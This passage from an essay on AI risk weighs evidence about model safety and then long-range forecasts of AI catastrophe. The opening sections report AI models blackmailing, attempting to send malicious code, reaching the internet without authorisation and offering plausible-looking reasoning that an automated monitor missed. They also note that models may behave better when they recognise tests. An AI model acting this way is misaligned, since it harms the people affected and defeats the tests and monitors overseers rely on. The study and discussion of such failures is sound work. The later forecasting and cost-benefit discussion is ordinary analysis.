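All of this evidence depends on someone being able to recognise bad behaviour. Blackmail and attempts to send malicious code to a stranger are easy to spot in a transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues already used an AI model, Opus 5, to sort the results, but people could check its sorting by reading the transcripts.

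Even at this level, evaluators sometimes judge badly, and an evaluator cannot correct a blind spot it shares with the model it trains. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues chose training examples with a preference model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. This worked less well than using a language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. They think the preference model, much like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

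Some encouraging evidence also suggests that AI can help with alignment. When Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour after training was about 1%, compared with 19% without that step. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and that both refused to help with it much less often than earlier models. These results support using today's models to help align their immediate successors, because people can still check whether the help worked.

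A claim about systems far more capable than their evaluators also depends on those systems behaving as well when nobody can check their work as when somebody can. No present experiment tests this, because researchers need a way to know the right answer to score the result. They can imitate the problem by having a weak evaluator supervise a stronger model and then asking experts to check the work. That would show whether good behaviour extends beyond what the weak evaluator can judge, but only for work the experts can judge.

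This weakness is already visible on a small scale. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in a separate incident with Mythos 5. The model's reasoning was wrong, but it made the harmful action look acceptable. A more capable system could presumably give better justifications, whether or not it intended to mislead anyone.

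### Will problems appear gradually?

Optimists can reply that developers do not have to solve the whole problem in advance, because failures will first appear in mild forms, developers will correct them, and the methods of correction will improve along with the models. Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's current process, which is to identify the likely cause of a failure, test that explanation, look for a repair that works on cases unlike those in training, then apply it to a large model and watch for surprises.

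Correcting failures makes a large difference to the ten-year calculation. If developers catch and repair nine out of ten failures before they do serious harm, a 95% chance of success at each step becomes 99.5%. Over 20 steps, the chance of avoiding an uncorrected failure rises from 36% to 90%. Reaching 99% would require repairing 99 out of 100 failures.

Several events fit the optimists' account. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in artificial tests and largely removed it. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, though this may be partly because they recognised the tests. The unauthorised actions discovered so far have also been rare in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, for signs that a model had reached the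 internet. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

Early signs of a problem help only if somebody acts on them in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in reports on earlier models. One of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after deploying Mythos 5.

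Problems also may not grow slowly. The rise from 8% to 60% in AISI's scenarios looks more like a jump, even allowing for the difficulties with testing Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its argument that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

Future releases could settle part of this disagreement. Before each one, a developer could forecast how often the new model will misbehave in tests that outsiders design after its training ends. The optimists' case would be stronger if misbehaviour in these tests became rarer over several generations at more than one company, mild versions of each failure appeared before serious ones, and repairs were ready before the next release. It would be weaker if repairs worked only on the tests that prompted them, old failures returned in stronger models, or a serious failure appeared without a milder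 version first.

Outsiders would need good access to check whether good behaviour carries over to later models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews and is examining the July incident independently.

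Even with full access, the evidence would build up slowly. If five generations in a row behaved well, the formula for repeated releases would give the sixth about an 86% chance of behaving well, assuming it resembled the others and nothing else were known. The same five generations would be much weaker evidence about the first generation whose work nobody could check, because its evaluators might miss a failure that needed correcting.

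## What do low estimates of AI risk over decades rest on, and are warnings any better?

Claims about the rest of the century cover AI systems that nobody has built, so they depend on judgement far more than on tests or the behaviour of today's models. The largest careful collection of such judgements is still the 2022 tournament, which produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction by 2100. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute also published the answers for nearer dates and those of about 30 AI experts:

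| Outcome | Group (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

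Both groups placed nearly all the danger after 2030. Less than 0.5% of the catastrophe risk that the superforecasters estimated for the century falls before then, compared with about 3% for the experts. A few years without a catastrophe therefore can't show which group is right. An observer who starts out thinking each group equally likely to be right should give the superforecasters a 50.1% chance if no AI catastrophe has happened by 2030, 51.1% if none has happened by 2050, and only 52.7% if none has happened by 2100. A single catastrophe would raise the experts' chance of being right to 85%, much as one nuclear war would have reversed the ranking of the 1997 forecasters.

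### How the forecasters arrived at their numbers

Over the tournament's four stages, forecasters worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their estimates. The organisers offered prizes for good reasoning. They could reward accuracy on questions up to 2030, but for later dates they instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best.

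The best reciprocal scorers, those who most accurately predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the danger. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. Some evidence suggests that good reciprocal scorers also make better short-range forecasts, which would favour the low estimates. But superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues' beliefs rather than better judgment about AI risk.

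The organisers had anticipated this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of the public in which people who gave odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not looked closely at this effect beforehand. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential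 risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, conceded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1% therefore doesn't mean much.

The experts may not represent their fields either. About 42% of all experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

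### Accuracy so far does not favour either side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' accuracy on 38 resolved short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, forecasters' track records don't help in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

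This was a weak test because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which left little difference in skill to compare with the risk estimates. Many of the questions were also about subjects such as hydrogen prices, and knowledge of these may have no bearing on AI.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and they may have been calm about the risk because they misunderstood AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, supports this interpretation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him recalling that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million. If they were calm because they expected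 slow progress, their estimates of the danger should have risen as AI improved.

A follow-up survey suggests that the superforecasters' low estimates rested only partly on expecting slow progress. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would therefore multiply their estimate by about four, but it would still be a sixth of the experts'. The remaining gap reflects disagreement about what AGI would do once it existed, and nobody's forecasts of that have been tested. The correction could be larger if AGI arrives long before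 2070, since there would be less time to prepare.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will show which group better judged the pace of AI, but it will be much weaker evidence of how well either judged the danger.

### Why sceptics start low

Many sceptics point out that new technologies have repeatedly disrupted societies without ending civilisation, and that people have usually found ways to regulate them, defend against them or live with them. But counting past technologies doesn't support an estimate as low as 0.38%. If 20 past technologies were comparable to AI and none ended civilisation, the formula for repeated releases gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of doing so, or 4.5%. It would take about 260 comparable technologies to bring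 that down to 0.38%. The record is also biased, because only a surviving civilisation can look back at it.

A sceptic therefore also needs a reason to think that AI in particular can't do it. Many tournament participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This is a good reason to rate extinction as much less likely than catastrophe, but it does little to justify the 2.13% estimate for catastrophe, which would require far fewer deaths.

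The argument that AI's effects will be slow gives better support to low estimates of risk over decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Two of the three had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

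The small effect of AI on employment and output up to late 2026 fits this view. But the view is a much stronger reason for reassurance about 2030 than about 2100, because even a technology that spreads slowly has time to spread in seventy years. Delay also helps only if people use it to prepare.

Slow institutions can even add to the danger. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it can use AI in treatment. A criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's network without any of these, while the hospital's defenders may have to wait for a budget. Kapoor and colleagues accept that capable models will be widely available and want society's resilience to be central to managing the risks. They say institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, so even in their view people still have to do the work of adapting.

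### Eight weeks of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament changed neither side's view much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If one side had known something the other did not, discussion should have brought them closer. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little risk of being proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

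The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues made in 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 worried participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

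| Question | Sceptics (median) | Worried participants (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
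| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Arguments made during the project explain only part of the small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The two sides also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

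An example from the Forecasting Research Institute shows why even a good crux achieves so little. A worried participant puts the risk at 25%, and would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The participant gives the event a 20% chance, so

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic's estimate might similarly rise from 1% to 3.4% after some other unlikely event, and otherwise fall to 0.4%. Each of them expects the most likely outcome to confirm what they already think. The two sides also tended to find different questions informative. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or lethal technology, while worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research.

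The last three rows of the table are probably the most useful. Both sides expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates for the next thousand years were not far apart. The thousand-year question covers more harms, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the sceptics' 30% can't be compared directly with their 0.12% for 2100. But their figure for 2100 is evidently low largely because they expect the dangerous period to come later, and forecasters have often misjudged how soon AI would reach a given ability.

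Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% described a change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

### What is left of a forecast without proven skill

A reader who doubts a forecast can give it a weight w between 0 and 1, and give the rest of the weight to a prior:

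new estimate = w × forecast + (1 − w) × prior

The table applies this to a reassuring forecast of 0.5% and a warning of 25%, for one reader whose prior is 1% and another whose prior is 20%:

| Weight on the forecast (w) | Forecast 0.5%, prior 1% | Forecast 0.5%, prior 20% | Forecast 25%, prior 1% | Forecast 25%, prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 20.2% | 24% |
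| 0.5 | 0.75% | 10.25% | 13% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 16.1% | 5.8% | 21% |
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |

If both readers give the reassuring forecast a weight of 0.2, one ends up at 0.9% and the other at 16.1%. Since they trust the same forecast equally, nearly all of their disagreement comes from their priors. If forecasting skill declines with distance, disagreements about the far future will increasingly depend on priors.

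It is hard to settle which prior is right. The sceptics in Rosenberg's project tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from people's general outlook.

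Superforecasters could object that this method discounts their forecast twice. A good forecaster who knows little about 2100 will already have stayed close to a prior, so the 0.38% estimate may need no further adjustment for uncertainty. The objection is fair if the forecasters are calibrated over such a long horizon, but nobody has shown that they are. It also implies that much of the 0.38% comes from the forecasters' own prior, so a reader with good reasons for a different prior need not adopt theirs.

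The weighted average also favours warnings. With a weight of 0.2, a 25% forecast raises a 1% prior to 5.8%, while a 0.5% forecast lowers it only to 0.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead would weaken the warning and strengthen the reassurance. The 25% forecast would raise the 1% prior to only 2.0%, and the 0.5% forecast would lower a 20% prior to 10.3% rather than 16.1%. No record of past forecasts shows which method works better for risks like this.

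### Warnings have no better record

Nobody has demonstrated skill at predicting catastrophes decades ahead, so high estimates deserve as much doubt as low ones. The worried participants' 20% is as untested as the sceptics' 0.12%. Published estimates also vary widely. Hadshar lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and another estimate of 0.0005% for the same date. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to explain a factor of 20,000.

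Some warnings show their reasoning in steps, which makes them easier to examine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in harmful ways by 2070, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of system, 80% that they would have strong reasons to, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than ones that only looked attractive, and 65% that some systems would then seek power with serious effects. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

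0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Raising the probability of each step by ten percentage points gives a risk of 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%. A ten-point error on such questions would not be surprising. The steps are still useful because a critic can say which one is wrong, whereas an intuition that the risk is 14% can't be checked this way.

Estimates that cover decades can also change quickly. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023, though the period it covered had hardly changed. New evidence can justify such a revision, but a figure that more than doubles in a year should not be treated as a measurement.

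Humanity's survival so far has not disproved the warnings, either. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century, the most pessimistic academic estimate known to the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If that risk were constant, it would be about 0.69% a year, which would have given humanity an 85% chance of surviving until 2026.

### Does uncertainty favour caution?

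Warnings may not need to be as accurate as reassurances. If a catastrophe costs L, and a precaution costs C and removes a share e of the risk p, the precaution is worth taking when

p × e × L > C

The dispute over probabilities matters less when the possible loss is larger. Suppose a precaution costs one unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%, so the worried participants would take it and the sceptics would not. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.02% and both groups would take the precaution.

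Some sceptics drew this conclusion themselves. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts were asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. So a low estimate of the risk by 2100 is often a poor guide to how much the forecaster would spend on prevention.

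Advocates of caution add that a society can reverse a decision to delay a technology but can't recover from extinction. But delay can also cause permanent losses. Suppose faster AI progress would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 8,000 to save as many of today's eight billion people, on average, as would die because of it. That reduction equals about 3% of the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk and 0.4% of the experts'. Nobody has measured whether a year's delay would lower the risk, or by how much.

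Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A pause could also let less careful developers take the lead, or leave people without AI tools they would need in a pandemic. These harms are as speculative as an AI takeover. But if a small, unproven chance of disaster can justify a restriction, then a small, unproven chance that the restriction causes one has to count too.

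The unequal harm from being wrong in each direction therefore best justifies precautions whose benefits don't depend on a distant forecast. Repairing insecure software, for example, helps against present attackers even if AI never becomes much more dangerous. Justifying a permanent ban on a whole line of research requires far more confidence about what would happen without the ban.

People also disagree about who has to prove their case. In the discussion of Rosenberg's project, one reader argued that the burden of proof falls on those who predict a break with history, because sceptics can point to a long record in which nothing like it has happened. Another thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument which fails to persuade good forecasters is probably one of them. The worried participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity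 to survive. Multiplying probabilities makes whichever outcome requires more steps look unlikely, so the estimate depends heavily on which outcome is treated as the default.

Whether to believe a prediction of disaster and whether to allow a system's release are separate questions. A prediction of extinction needs evidence before anyone should believe it, but a developer who wants to release a hazardous system can still owe the public a safety case, even if nobody can prove that the system would cause a disaster.

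### How long can present actions make a difference?

Some arguments for caution also count everyone who might live in the distant future. There could be so many of these people that even a minute reduction in extinction risk would outweigh any benefit to people alive today. But these arguments assume that present actions will still make a predictable difference much later. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney says he knows of no data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead, so he models how the effects of present actions might fade.

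Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent an existential catastrophe would have a tiny chance of making a lasting difference. To estimate that chance, he assumes that $1 million buys two trillionths of humanity's labour over the next thousand years. If all of humanity's labour over that period could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, $1 million would raise it by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

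Even a successful effort can come undone. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* calls the threats to lasting influence "exogenous nullifying events". For instance, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that a difference lasts t years is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the effort is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

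where v(t) is the value of each year in which civilisation survives. If v stays the same for ever, the result is p × v ÷ r. With ten billion years of healthy life enjoyed each year, the long-term effort would beat public health only if r were below about one in 50 million. Tarsney also considers a future in which humanity settles other star systems and the value of each year grows enormously. The long-term effort then wins if r is below about 0.0135% a year, a rate at which half of the influence survives for about 5,100 years.

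In this model, a high estimate of permanent danger weakens the long-term case for prevention. At Rees's 0.69% a year, a preventive effort loses half its influence within a century, because a civilisation saved from one catastrophe would probably soon meet another. The case is stronger if the danger is concentrated in a period that humanity can get through, but claiming that it is requires another long-range forecast.

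Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and will act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but for others it may depend on uncertain facts about the future. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggests that long-term effects decide fewer choices than many longtermists suppose.

One can argue for preventing an AI catastrophe this century without counting those distant generations. Applied to the eight billion people alive today, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate gives about 30 million expected deaths. Anyone making that argument still has to show that a particular precaution would reduce the number.
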